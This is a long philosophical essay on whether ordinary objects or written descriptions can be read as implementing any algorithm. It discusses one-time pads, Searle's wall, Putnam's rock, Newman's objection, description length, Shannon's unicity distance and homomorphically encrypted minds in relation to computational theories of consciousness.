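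Cryptographers call this construction the one-time pad. Two people share a secret random key as long as the message and use it only once. The sender applies the key to the message, and the receiver applies it again to recover the original. An eavesdropper who intercepts 11010010 cannot rule out any eight-digit message, because for each one some key would have produced this string. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, lists the XOR cipher among many everyday cases of people reinterpreting bits, and concludes that there is no limit to how we may interpret them.

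Stoica also describes a working device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each of which has two positions. Depending on which positions we label "true", the device can be any of eight logic gates, including AND and OR. There are 16 possible functions from two inputs to one output, and relabelling never makes this device an XOR gate. Only one of the four combinations of knob and switch positions moves the pointer to its second position, whereas an XOR gate gives each output for two combinations. But a written table of four digits can be read as any of the 16 functions, given a suitable key.

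The one-time pad also suggests a different conclusion from Percy's. A cryptographer would normally say only that the intercepted string reveals nothing about which of the 256 messages the sender wrote, not that it contains all of them. Percy faces the same choice about what a working machine's outputs mean. Since no meaning is privileged, either all of them are present or none are, and he finds "none" more plausible because a finite machine would otherwise have infinite capabilities. For descriptions, however, he concludes that all the algorithms are present. Switching to "none" would not help someone who believes in conscious descriptions, because then no sheet of paper would describe an algorithm by itself, and so no sheet could be conscious because of the algorithm it describes.

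### What "sufficiently information-dense" can mean

How dense a structure has to be for step 4 depends on which rules count as languages.

If any rule is allowed, an engineer can stipulate that a single pencil dot means the adder, or that it means the complete specification of a human brain. Density is then irrelevant, because one mark is enough. Stoica's earlier complaint that the string "0" could specify every universe relies on the same freedom to choose a rule. But a dot is either present or absent, so any one language can use it to distinguish at most two algorithms, while distinguishing all 256 two-input devices takes eight binary digits.

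We might therefore require a language to read each digit of the text from a different part of the structure, as the key languages do. A structure is then dense if it has at least as many parts as the text has digits, and Percy's pail of water easily has enough. Even if a description of the brain used a thousand digits for each connection between neurons, the pail would have ten billion atoms for every digit.

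The parts do not have to vary. A row of eight identical pale pebbles, 00000000, describes the adder if we use the key 00101001. A uniform row like this would not normally count as information-dense, so Percy's phrase is misleading. The structure only needs enough parts that a reader can tell apart, even if only by position. In this example the key is the adder's own table, so the pebbles probably contribute nothing.

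Telling the parts apart is harder with water than with pebbles. The molecules are alike and constantly moving, so the language would have to identify them by their positions at a particular instant. Somebody also has to choose which differences count. The same pebbles could give one string if we sorted them by colour and another if we sorted by size. Suber counts this choice as part of devising a language, and requires only that an object be "sufficiently determinate" to show a pattern.

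If languages have to work part by part, step 4 is slightly too strong. An algorithm's text can be arbitrarily long, so no finite structure has enough parts to be read as every algorithm in a given notation. But Percy's argument depends only on reading a structure as one algorithm that is supposed to suffice for consciousness, and any structure with enough parts for that algorithm's text can be read that way.

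If we instead fix the language before we look at the structure, the text has to be there already, by design or by luck. Eight coin tosses spell out the adder in the row language once in 256 attempts on average, and each additional digit halves the chance. Suppose each of the 10^27 atoms in the pail supplies one random binary digit, and we search the resulting string for ordinary text in ASCII, with eight digits per character. We would expect to find any given ten-character phrase about 800 times, but the chance of finding a given thirteen-character phrase at all would be about 1 in 20,000.

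A description of a brain would be far longer than thirteen characters, so we could be almost certain that the pail didn't contain one. Percy similarly warns that, in running systems, a huge number of possible arrangements doesn't guarantee that something extremely rare will occur. Step 4 is therefore true of everyday objects only if we can choose the language after seeing the object. Percy's step 3, that nothing makes an earlier choice better than a later one, is meant to justify this.

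### The wall, the library and the digits of pi

Searle's wall is the best-known example of an ordinary object that computes everything. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argues that we define a carburettor by the physical effects it has to produce, whereas something is a computer if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states in the right way. This is why, he says, cognitive scientists accept that a computer could be made out of trained pigeons, though nobody claims this of a carburettor.

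Searle infers that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements is "isomorphic with the formal structure of Wordstar". He adds that if the wall is big enough, it is also running every other program, including any program that the brain runs.

Searle does not explain how to find the pattern in the wall or how big the wall has to be. We can estimate the size for a static version of the example, in which the wall at one instant has to contain the text of a program 400,000 binary digits (50 kilobytes) long. If we can choose the language after seeing how the molecules are arranged, we need only 400,000 molecules, and a speck of plaster too small to see would be enough. If the language is fixed in advance, the chance that a wall of randomly arranged molecules contains the program is less than 1 in 10^120,000, and a wall the size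 of a city would hardly improve it. The example is therefore convincing only if we can choose the language freely.

Searle's own claim is about a wall that runs a program, and Hilary Putnam gave a separate argument for it. Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation could probably block the claim, but he does not think this would solve the deeper problem that something is a symbol only relative to an observer who treats it as one. For a written algorithm, this problem amounts to Percy's step 3.

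Percy compares the wall to the library in Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel", which contains every possible 410-page book in an alphabet of 25 symbols. Any description of an algorithm short enough to fit in a book is already in the library in its usual notation, so nobody has to invent a language to find it, as they would with the wall. The number of books in the library has more than 1.8 million digits, and walls and pails come nowhere near containing every possible text.

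The librarian who narrates the story also believes that every combination of letters has a meaning in some secret language. If he is right, and readers may choose among all such languages, a single book could be read as any book in the library.

Percy also says that every book ever written, and every algorithm for a Turing machine, occurs somewhere in the digits of pi. But nobody has proved that pi contains every finite string of digits. It would if pi were normal, meaning that all strings of the same length occur equally often in the long run, but this is also unproven. A number's digits can go on forever without settling into a repeating pattern and still leave out some strings. For example, 0.101001000100001… never contains a 2 or two 1s in a row. Percy could instead have used 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order and therefore contains every finite string.

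Either number would support a claim only about arithmetic. Percy tries to connect arithmetic to physical systems by saying that many of their features correspond to very long numbers, though he concedes that there may be limits such as the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. If lengths have no meaning below that scale, the length of a one-metre rod has only about 35 digits, enough for about fourteen ASCII characters. Percy then appeals to the huge number of ways to map numbers to letters. If we can choose any mapping, we no longer need pi, because a short row of pebbles could be read as a description of the adder just as well.

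### Newman's objection

The general form of step 4 is older than computers. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that we know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about it.

Newman first defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are related. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other. The dots joined by lines then have the same structure as the people related by acquaintance.

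He then points out that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are the right number of them. For example, the counter cycles through four states when its hold switch is off. We can pair four pebbles with these states in any way we like, then say that one pebble "precedes" another if the counter goes from the first pebble's state to the second's. Under this relation, the pebbles have the structure of the counter's cycle. So we learn only that a collection has four members when we are told that some relation gives it this structure.

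Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, reproduces Russell's letter accepting Newman's criticism. Russell says that Newman has shown his statements to be "either false or trivial", and that he is somewhat ashamed of having missed the point. He explains that he had not really meant that we know only structure, because he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events are connected in space and time. The letter's meaning is disputed, since Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from it. Votsis writes in *Is Structure Not Enough* that philosophers paid little attention to Newman's paper until William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived it in 1985.

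The same reasoning applies to step 4. The parts of a pattern correspond to Newman's collection, the algorithm to the structure, and the language to the relation we are free to choose. If we require only that some language turns the pattern into the algorithm, any pattern with enough parts can be read as that algorithm.

A natural reply is that "precedes" isn't a real relation between pebbles, because we made it up by listing the pairs we wanted. Newman considers this reply using four objects, *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between *a* and each of the others but not among those three. We could define the relation by a list, but it is also the relation of being "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is genuine but trivial. Since we can always find a relation like this once the objects have names, Russell would have to say that only important relations count. Newman replies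 that we cannot tell which relations are important if we know only which things they connect. He thinks it would be absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

In his view, Russell has to say which relation he means, and the best candidate is being next to each other in the causal order. A computationalist who requires execution can similarly require that the relation be causation. The pebbles then lack the counter's structure, because no pebble causes another. Someone who thinks a written algorithm is enough for consciousness needs some other reason to prefer one language over another.

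Newman adds that anyone who singles out a special class of relations must also show that the class excludes some structures. Languages that only rearrange digits or swap 0 and 1 throughout meet this requirement, because 11010010 does not describe the adder in any of them. But we would still need a reason to think that only those languages count.

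## How much of the algorithm the language supplies

Given Newman's objection, anyone who believes that descriptions can be conscious needs a reason to prefer some languages to others. One possible reason comes from the row of identical pebbles, which describes the adder only under the key 00101001. That key is the adder's own table, so whoever supplies the language has already supplied the algorithm. An engineer can state the rules of the row language, however, without knowing which device she is about to read. If every arbitrary language has to include the algorithm as the pebble key does, then languages are not on a par, and step 3 of Percy's argument is false.

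To test this reply, we need to measure how much of an algorithm comes from the language and how much comes from the pattern.

### Description length

The *description length* of a string is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed reference machine. A string of a million zeros has a small description length, because a program of a few dozen characters can print it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in 500 of any given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

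We can measure a language in the same way by writing it as a program, called a decoder, that takes a pattern and outputs the text of an algorithm in some standard notation. The row language needs only a short decoder, even for very large tables. A key language for million-digit texts needs a decoder that contains a million-digit key, unless the key has a shorter description.

These lengths depend on the reference machine, but only up to a point. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, states the relevant result, known as the invariance theorem. Let K_P(x) and K_Q(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that output a string x in two universal programming languages, P and Q. Then there is a constant c such that

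|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

To prove this, we turn a program in Q into a program in P by putting an interpreter for Q, written in P, in front of it. This adds the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. If the interpreter in each direction takes at most 100,000 bits, a string with a description length of 10 million bits in one language has a description length between 9.9 and 10.1 million bits in the other.

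The adder is too small for this measure to be useful. Its table has only eight digits, and any program that states the row convention is much longer, so a program that prints the table directly is always shorter than one that reads it from something else. The measure becomes useful when the text is much longer than the rules for reading it, as it would be for any plausible description of a mind.

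### What a decoder has to contain

We can find out how much an arbitrary pattern contributes by counting decoders. There are 2^k strings of exactly k bits, so there are fewer than 2^(d+1) decoders of at most d bits. Suppose a structure has n places where a decoder could start reading. Each decoder produces at most one text from each starting point, so all of them together produce fewer than n × 2^(d+1) texts. But there are 2^m texts of m bits. The decoders can produce all of these only if

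d > m − log₂ n − 1.

For example, a large glass of water has about 10^25 molecules. If each molecule is a possible starting point, log₂ n is about 83. To read any program of a million bits into the water, we need decoders of up to 999,916 bits. The water therefore saves us at most 84 bits, about ten characters of ordinary text, and the language has to supply the rest. Shorter decoders can reach only some of the programs, and those of 999,906 bits or fewer reach at most about one in 1,000.

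A bigger structure hardly helps, because the saving grows only with the logarithm of n. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could register about 10^90 bits, or about 10^120 if gravity can store information too. If we could start reading at any of those 10^120 bits, we would save about 400 bits out of the million.

If we fix the language beforehand, we are hardly more likely to find a specified text by searching the whole universe than by searching the pail of water. A text of 1,000 bits has 125 ASCII characters, roughly one sentence. A random string of that length has about a 1 in 10^301 chance of matching it, so even with 10^120 random bits to search, the expected number of matches is about 10^-181. The longest specified text we could reasonably hope to find by chance anywhere in the universe has about 50 characters.

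The counting bound applies to most texts, but there can be exceptions. If a million-bit program is so repetitive that its description length is only 50,000 bits, a decoder of about that length can output the program without using the water. The relevant quantity is therefore the description length of the algorithm's text, which may be much smaller than the number of digits on the page.

A disk that holds the program is another exception. The decoder only has to copy what is there, so it can be short. For nearly all other programs of that length, the disk does not make the decoder any shorter. So if we say that a pattern describes an algorithm only when the decoder is much shorter than the algorithm, the disk describes its own program, but the glass of water does not. Step 4, which claims that any dense structure describes every algorithm, is false under this definition.

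However, an arbitrary language doesn't always contain the algorithm. The key 00101001 for the blank row of pebbles does, but the key 11111011, which turns the coin tosses 11010010 into the adder, does not. As with a one-time pad, you can't learn anything about the adder from either the key or the tosses alone. Cryptographers use this method to split a secret between two people so that neither can learn any of it alone.

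The counting bound shows only that the tosses don't shorten the description, because the key is as long as the table. A defender of step 4 could reply that the tosses and the key contribute equally. But then only the tosses and the key together describe the adder.

### Why a long text rarely has two readings

Two short languages can still give the same text different meanings, as the row and column languages do with 00101001. Cryptographers have studied whether this can happen with long texts, because they need to know when an intercepted message has only one possible solution. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, answered the question in 1949.

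His method is easiest to see with a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another throughout a message. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. If English used all 26 letters equally often and in no particular order, each letter would carry 4.7 bits of information. But English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy* of English.

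Redundancy is what exposes a wrong key. Each additional letter makes it about nine times less likely that the text produced by a wrong key will still look like English, since 2^3.2 is about 9. For a message of L letters, the expected number of wrong keys that give sensible English is roughly

2^(88 − 3.2L).

With 20 letters, this number is about 17 million. It falls to one at about 28 letters, a length Shannon called the *unicity distance*, and with 40 letters it is less than one trillionth. An analyst who finds a sensible solution to a 40-letter message can be confident it is the right one.

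The philosopher Daniel Dennett turns this into a general principle about interpretation, which he calls the cryptographer's maxim. The maxim is that someone who finds one solution to a puzzle has found the only one (quoted in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett*, 2013). He allows that special circumstances can permit two solutions. A crossword compiler can design a grid with two sets of correct answers, but designing one takes a great deal of effort.

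Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, uses a similar constraint to deny that everything is a computer. If a system has only two symbols, which mean "life is like a bagel" and "life is not like a bagel", we can swap their meanings without trouble. But we can't swap "true" and "false", or "if" and "not", throughout English and expect the result to make sense unless we also change everything else. Harnad calls systems like the bagel one trivial, and thinks a wall implements only a trivial computation. He admits that the distinction still has to be formalized.

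In *Re: Harnad (2) on Computation and Cognition*, an online exchange about Harnad's paper, someone asks whether every symbol system might have a systematic interpretation that nobody has found. The reply is that perhaps we cannot rule this out, but complexity theory may help because it distinguishes random strings from nonrandom ones. The counting bound supports this suggestion. Every string has a systematic interpretation if it can be as long as the string, but few random strings have a much shorter one.

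Shannon's result depends on the same restriction. With a one-time pad, the key grows as fast as the message, so the analyst never reaches the unicity distance. The maxim therefore shows only that a long, redundant text will probably have just one sensible reading if we have already limited ourselves to short languages. It cannot show that arbitrary languages are illegitimate.

Every eight-digit string is a valid table in both the row language and the column language, so reading a table in the wrong language never produces nonsense that would reveal the mistake. The same is true of much larger tables. Ordinary program texts are more redundant. Most random strings of characters break the grammar of any programming language, so a wrong language is easier to detect.

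Harnad mentions one exception that holds at any length. In logic, we can swap "and" with "or" if we also swap "true" with "false". The same swap turns a circuit diagram of a billion gates into another coherent diagram. This ambiguity need not worry a computationalist, because the two readings describe the same pattern of transitions under different labels. The ambiguity between the adder and the comparator is more serious, because they differ in more than their labels.

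An intercepted message also differs from a pail of water because someone wrote it. Shannon's analyst knows that the message is in English and what kind of cipher the sender used. She is trying to find out what the sender wrote, and there is a fact about this even if she never discovers it. Nobody wrote anything in the water, so an author's intention cannot make one reading of it the right one.

### Waterfalls, integers and blueprints

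The replies so far concern a language's length. Computer scientists usually answer Searle and Putnam with an argument about how much work it takes to apply the language.

Aaronson discusses a version of their claim that uses a waterfall. The laws of physics take different initial states of the waterfall to different final states. We can number some of the initial states, then number the final states however we like. Suppose we want the waterfall to compute a rule that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. We write "3" on the final state that follows initial state 1, "1" on the one that follows 2, and "2" on the one that follows 3. The same method works for any one-to-one rule, including one that represents a program for playing chess.

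Aaronson asks how we would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. We would need an efficient program to translate the board position into an initial state of the waterfall, and the final state back into a good move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that this program would itself work out the chess move. More precisely, he conjectures that any chess program that uses the waterfall can be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't use it and needs similar time and memory. Nobody has proved this. If it is true, there is a sense in which the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, and that sense doesn't depend on the observer.

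Aaronson assumes a reasonable way of encoding the waterfall's states. He defends this by arguing that every computational problem comes with similar assumptions. Finding a number's prime factors is trivial if the number is given as a list of them, but then whoever wrote the list has already factored it. Complexity theorists face a similar problem when they show that two problems are equally hard by translating one into the other. The translation shows nothing if the translator could solve the problem alone, so they restrict the translator, for example by giving it very little memory. Aaronson suggests applying the same rule to waterfalls, so that the claim that a waterfall computes chess moves has content only if the translator could not play chess unaided.

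*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a post on Less Wrong, makes the point with whole numbers. We can match the first step of any computation with 1, the second with 2, and so on, and then claim that the integers carry out the computation. But somebody has to carry out the computation before they can write down the matching. According to the post, it is therefore misleading to say the computation happens in the integers, or in the wall.

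A commenter objects that nobody needs to write the matching down. If a computation is enough for consciousness and a suitable matching exists in principle, the popcorn should be conscious whether or not anyone has worked the matching out. This is a good objection to the claim that the work happened elsewhere, since there may have been no such work. It is weaker against Aaronson's rule, which restricts which kinds of translator count but doesn't require anyone to build one. Another commenter says that the post rules out some interpretations but doesn't solve the general problem of which ones are correct. The post's author accepts that "refuting" may be too strong a word.

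Antognini gives an example that lets us calculate how much interpretation it takes to read a program's run into noise. In a very hot iron bar, each atom's magnetic moment flips randomly between up and down. Many observers watch the bar, and each uses a different rule to read the atoms as 0s and 1s. One reverses the reading of the first atom, another the second, and another both the first and third. Antognini claims that with enough observers, one will see the bar run a program for consciousness.

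Suppose the run has ten steps with 1,000 digits at each step, so its trace has 10,000 digits. If the observers differ only in which of 1,000 chosen atoms they reverse, there are 2^1000 of them, but the trace has to match at every step, so the expected number of successes is about 2^-9000. They will do much better if they can also choose which atom represents which digit. Each digit needs an atom with one particular history of ten ups and downs, and about one atom in 1,024 has it. But picking one atom out of 1,024 takes ten bits, the same as the number of digits in that part of the trace. The observers' choices therefore contain as much information as the trace they claim to find.

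The argument about work has so far concerned traces, and it changes when we try to read a *description* into noise. To make a key that turns random digits into a program's text, we need to know the text, but we don't need to run the program. Consider a program of a million bits that takes a year to run at a billion steps a second. Making a key for its text takes about a million simple operations. Making a key for its trace means first working out what happens in about 3 × 10^16 steps, unless there is a shortcut. The two-digit counter has one, because we can find its state after a million ticks by taking the remainder when we divide a million by four, but nobody expects such a shortcut for a brain.

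| What we read into noise | Approximate length of the language | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| A description of m bits | m bits | m operations |
| A trace, by running the algorithm inside the decoder | m bits, plus the starting state | The whole run |
| A trace, by using a key | The length of the trace | The whole run, to make the key |

A critic of Searle can therefore say that the supposed computation in the wall happens in the translator. Neither the noise nor the language involves a run, so a critic of conscious descriptions can rely only on length, and object that the language supplies the text. This objection is also awkward for someone who thinks that descriptions can be conscious. If a written algorithm is enough for experience, then a key that spells out the algorithm in ordinary notation, such as 00101001 for the blank pebbles, should be enough without the pebbles.

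Description length can be a poor measure of how much computation has been done. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson (2014) imagines something like Moravec's interactive script for a whole brain: a table of responses to every possible sequence of stimuli, much larger than the observable universe. He asks whether the table could produce consciousness "just by sitting there doing nothing". Its description length is hardly greater than that of the program for simulating the brain, since a short addition to the program could print the whole table. But to print it, the computer would have to simulate the brain's response to every possible sequence. Description length therefore barely distinguishes the table from the program, even though only the table contains the results of those simulations.

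### Weighting readings by simplicity

We could accept all languages and give the longer ones less weight, instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The cryptographers Wei Dai and Hal Finney developed an idea of this kind, called UDASSA, in online discussions. The name combines the abbreviations for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption".

The universal distribution gives each program of k bits a weight of 2^-k. The weight of a string is the total weight of the programs that output it. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the total for all strings from exceeding 1. Under the self-selection assumption, each of us should reason as if we were a random choice from all possible moments of experience, with these weights as the probabilities. This makes precise Moravec's assumption that we are most likely to find ourselves in the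 simplest worlds that could contain us.

A program can output a description of somebody's experience by simulating the universe, going to a particular place in it, and decoding what is there. The decoder can presumably be fairly short if the place is a living brain, but for a glass of water it has to supply nearly everything. If this makes the program a million bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030. The near-panpsychism in Percy's step 5 then seems harmless, because the minds that are in some sense in the water have almost none of the total weight.

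The theory also implies that the water is irrelevant. A program could ignore the universe and print the description of the experience directly, and it would be about as long as the decoder for the water. Every experience that a program can describe therefore has some weight, even without a physical object. Anyone who rejects Tegmark's and Moravec's view that minds exist as abstract structures will probably reject this too.

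The weighting also doesn't show that a mind has to run. Suppose a book contains a mind's algorithm in plain notation. A fairly short program could simulate the universe, find the book, run the algorithm and output the resulting experience. The weight depends on the program's length, not on how long the program takes or whether anyone in the universe ever opens the book, so the book could have a substantial weight. A *speed prior* would reduce that weight because it also gives less weight to programs that take longer, but choosing one for this reason assumes that running matters.

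Antognini objects to appeals to simple encodings because there is no clear measure of simplicity. Description length is a clear measure, but only once we have chosen a reference machine, which is itself a language. We can design a machine that treats the single digit 0 as an instruction to apply a particular million-digit key to a particular glass of water. If a program starts with 1, the machine skips the 1 and runs the rest normally. This machine is universal, and the reading of the water takes only one bit to describe on it. The invariance theorem allows this because it limits the difference in description length between two universal machines only to within a constant, which for this machine and an ordinary one can be as large as a million bits.

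The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about scientific reasoning in 1955. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are green until 2030 and blue afterwards". But if our language had the word "grue" for things that are green until 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse, the second claim would be short and the first would be long. Aaronson replies that translating between such languages usually lengthens a description by only a limited amount, so the choice of vocabulary matters less as problems get larger. He doesn't claim to have solved the riddle, and he thinks the question of why "green" suits the world better than "grue" is more about the world than about language.

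His reply only partly works here, because a theory of consciousness has to apply to one particular glass of water and one particular algorithm, both of fixed size. But if we need even one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 connections, an interpreter of ten million bits would change the total by only one part in ten million. People who use ordinary programming languages would therefore agree about the water. Only someone who built a machine for the purpose would disagree, and the theorem gives us no grounds for excluding that person.

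Even if everyone agreed on a machine, it would still be unclear why experience should depend on description length. A commenter on the Less Wrong post about Searle's wall proposes a test that shows the difficulty. We take the length of the shortest program that turns a record of swirling sand into a record of a brain's activity, and divide it by the length of the shortest program that produces the brain's record without the sand. A ratio near 0 would suggest that the sand contains the brain's activity, and a ratio near 1 would suggest that it doesn't. But the commenter suspects that the test assumes a "human-friendly" way of writing both records down, which seems to make it depend on a conscious reader again.

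Scientists have a reason to prefer simple hypotheses, because they want to know which hypothesis is true. The readings of a glass of water are not rival hypotheses, because everyone can agree on where each molecule is and which reading each language gives. Unless we assume that one reading is privileged, there is no further fact that simplicity could help us discover. UDASSA avoids this problem by treating the weights as probabilities of finding oneself in various situations, and the writer Brian Tomasik uses simplicity to decide how much different minds matter morally. Neither use explains why a long decoder should prevent a pattern from having an experience.

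### Minds under encryption

A language can be short to describe but hard to find. An encrypted text, for example, can have a short key that nobody could discover in the lifetime of the universe.

The relevant kind is *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The XOR keys already allow this for half of the adder. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 1, and we encrypt them with the key digits 1 and 0 to get 0 and 1. Someone who doesn't know the key can XOR the encrypted digits to get 1. We XOR the two key digits, also getting 1, and use that to decrypt the answer. The result is 0, the correct value of output A.

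This does not work for output B, because the correction that an encrypted AND needs depends on the secret inputs as well as on the key. Craig Gentry, a cryptographer, found the first scheme that handles both addition and multiplication, from which any computation can be built. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a message to an online mailing list, describes how this would apply to a simulated brain. We write the simulation as a circuit and replace each operation with its encrypted version. Then we give somebody an encrypted brain state and ask them to run the simulation for a simulated year. When we decrypt the result, we get the state of the brain a year later.

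Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with a thought experiment based on this. Somebody runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. To anyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to turn one meaningless string into another. Aaronson asks whether it would still be producing your consciousness.

By the standard of description length, the encrypted states contain the mind. If a program can generate the key from a random 512-bit seed, the decoder consists of that seed and some standard software, and is tiny compared with a description of a brain. The encrypted states supply nearly everything else, just as an ordinary disk does. But there are about 10^154 possible seeds, and Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations since it began, so nobody will ever find the seed if the only way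 is to try them all.

Aaronson's rule about translators also counts in favour of the encrypted mind, because a translator that has the key can decrypt the states efficiently without being able to simulate a brain. The only difficulty is finding this translator, and the rule requires only that it exist.

In *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, a 2025 post on Less Wrong, the author argues step by step that the encrypted mind is probably conscious:

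1. A digital computer that runs the right program can be conscious.
2. Encrypting the program while keeping the key beside the computer makes no difference, because encryption is only another layer of software.
3. Moving the key away by a centimetre makes no difference, and neither does repeating this until the key is a light-year away.
4. Destroying the key at that distance makes no difference, because nothing that happens there could affect the computer for a year.

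The author infers that some facts about minds cannot be worked out efficiently even from complete knowledge of physics. Either these facts have no efficient explanation in reality, or reality has more computing power than physics does, or it contains information that physics leaves out. The author finds the first option unsatisfactory, arguing that experiences must come from some reasonably efficient process and citing the speed prior. A commenter replies that a physical state may completely determine how a rainbow looks to someone even if nobody could calculate it efficiently. On this view, the encrypted mind shows only that some facts are hard for outsiders to discover.

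Another commenter asks whether, if minds can be encrypted, any string of bits encodes every possible mind. By Shannon's calculation, it does not if the keys have to be short. Suppose the decrypted text has a million bits, of which only 10,000 are redundant. With 2^512 possible keys, the expected number of wrong keys that produce sensible text is about 2^-9488. The post's author says similarly in the discussion that almost all short keys would decrypt to noise.

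*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of homomorphic encryption to reach the opposite conclusion from the Less Wrong post. It argues that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular human, so uploading a mind would generally not preserve its consciousness. An argument from ambiguity is strongest when the key is as long as the data, because the data can then be read in any way. It is much weaker against a simulation with a short key, because a second sensible reading would be extremely unlikely unless somebody had designed it.

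All of these encrypted minds are running. The computer goes through its states whether or not anyone has the key. Outsiders need the key only to find out what the states represent. We can also encrypt a program's text, store it on a disk and never run it. The key is then part of what connects the digits to the algorithm, so destroying it raises a more awkward question for someone who thinks descriptions can be conscious.

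If a disk describes an algorithm whenever a short enough decoder is mathematically possible, the encrypted disk is still conscious after the key is destroyed. No feasible test could distinguish it from a disk of random digits, which on this view has no such experience. If the disk describes the algorithm only while somebody can read it, the experience would stop when the last copy of the key burned, even if that happened a light-year away and nothing on the disk changed.

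## What running an algorithm settles and what it leaves open

A computationalist can avoid these puzzles about keys by requiring that the algorithm run. An encrypted disk in a drawer is then no more conscious than a blank one, whoever has the key. But this helps only if there is a fact about which algorithm a running system executes. Searle used his example of the wall to argue that there isn't. Hilary Putnam had already published a proof of a similar claim in 1988, and used it against the computational view of the mind, which he had once defended.

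### Putnam's proof

Putnam's proof is in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite automata without inputs or outputs, which are just lists of states, each with one successor. Putnam doesn't define implementation explicitly, but Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the definition Putnam seems to rely on. A physical system implements an automaton during some period if we can map the system's states to the automaton's states so that each physical state the system is in causes it to enter one that maps to the successor state.

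Putnam argues that any object that isn't shielded from its surroundings, such as a rock, implements an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, from 12:00 to 12:07.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it slightly.
2. We divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the set of exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
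3. We define physical state *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and physical state *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. We map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock goes through *abababa*, which corresponds to ABABABA.
5. The laws of physics and the conditions around the rock determine each change, so each state causes the next.

The rock is also a counter over the same seven intervals. With its hold switch off, the two-digit counter goes through 00 01 10 11 00 01 10. We can map s₁ and s₅ to 00, s₂ and s₆ to 01, s₃ and s₇ to 10, and s₄ to 11. Only our grouping of the rock's states has changed, and we have to know the counter's trace to write this grouping.

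Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, credits an early version of the argument to Ian Hinckfuss, who in the 1970s imagined a bucket of water in the sun with the functional organization of a person. If the right computation is enough for a mind, the bucket has one. Shagrir adds that each of us should then have every possible mind, since our brains are also open physical systems.

One might object that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states falls in the right place. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that accepted physical states also group dissimilar possibilities together. For example, very different arrangements of a rock's atoms can have the same thermal energy, and the same logical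 state of a computer can correspond to different electrical signals in different places.

### What would have happened

Chalmers objects instead that the rock goes through the right sequence of states only by accident. Implementation requires that if the system were in state *a*, however it got there, it would move to state *b*. Putnam's construction fails this test in two ways.

The first concerns the changes that did occur. To show that *a* leads to *b*, Putnam uses information about what reaches the rock from outside during both the current minute and the next. If the Sun had been slightly further away, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. Chalmers draws a comparison with gravity. If two bodies attracted each other only from 12:00 to 12:07 today, because of unusual surroundings, we would not call that a law.

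The second concerns changes that didn't occur. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and would alternate between them if it started in either. Putnam has matched the rock's seven minutes to only one trace of the automaton, and nothing in those minutes corresponds to C or D.

Putnam objected that such counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his counterfactuals do not, because they require the transition to occur in all or most situations in which the system is in state *a*, regardless of how similar those situations are to the actual one.

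This reply convinced many philosophers, but Chalmers himself went on to show that it isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can then map its states to the four-state automaton as follows:

| | Clock at an odd tick | Clock at an even tick |
|---|---|---|
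| Dial at 1 | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the object alternates between A and B. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have alternated between C and D. All the required conditionals are true, including those about states that never occur. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, as long as the dial has enough positions and the clock never runs out of new states. Many objects meet these conditions at least approximately. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and Sprevak notes that we could supply both parts by putting a wristwatch inside the system.

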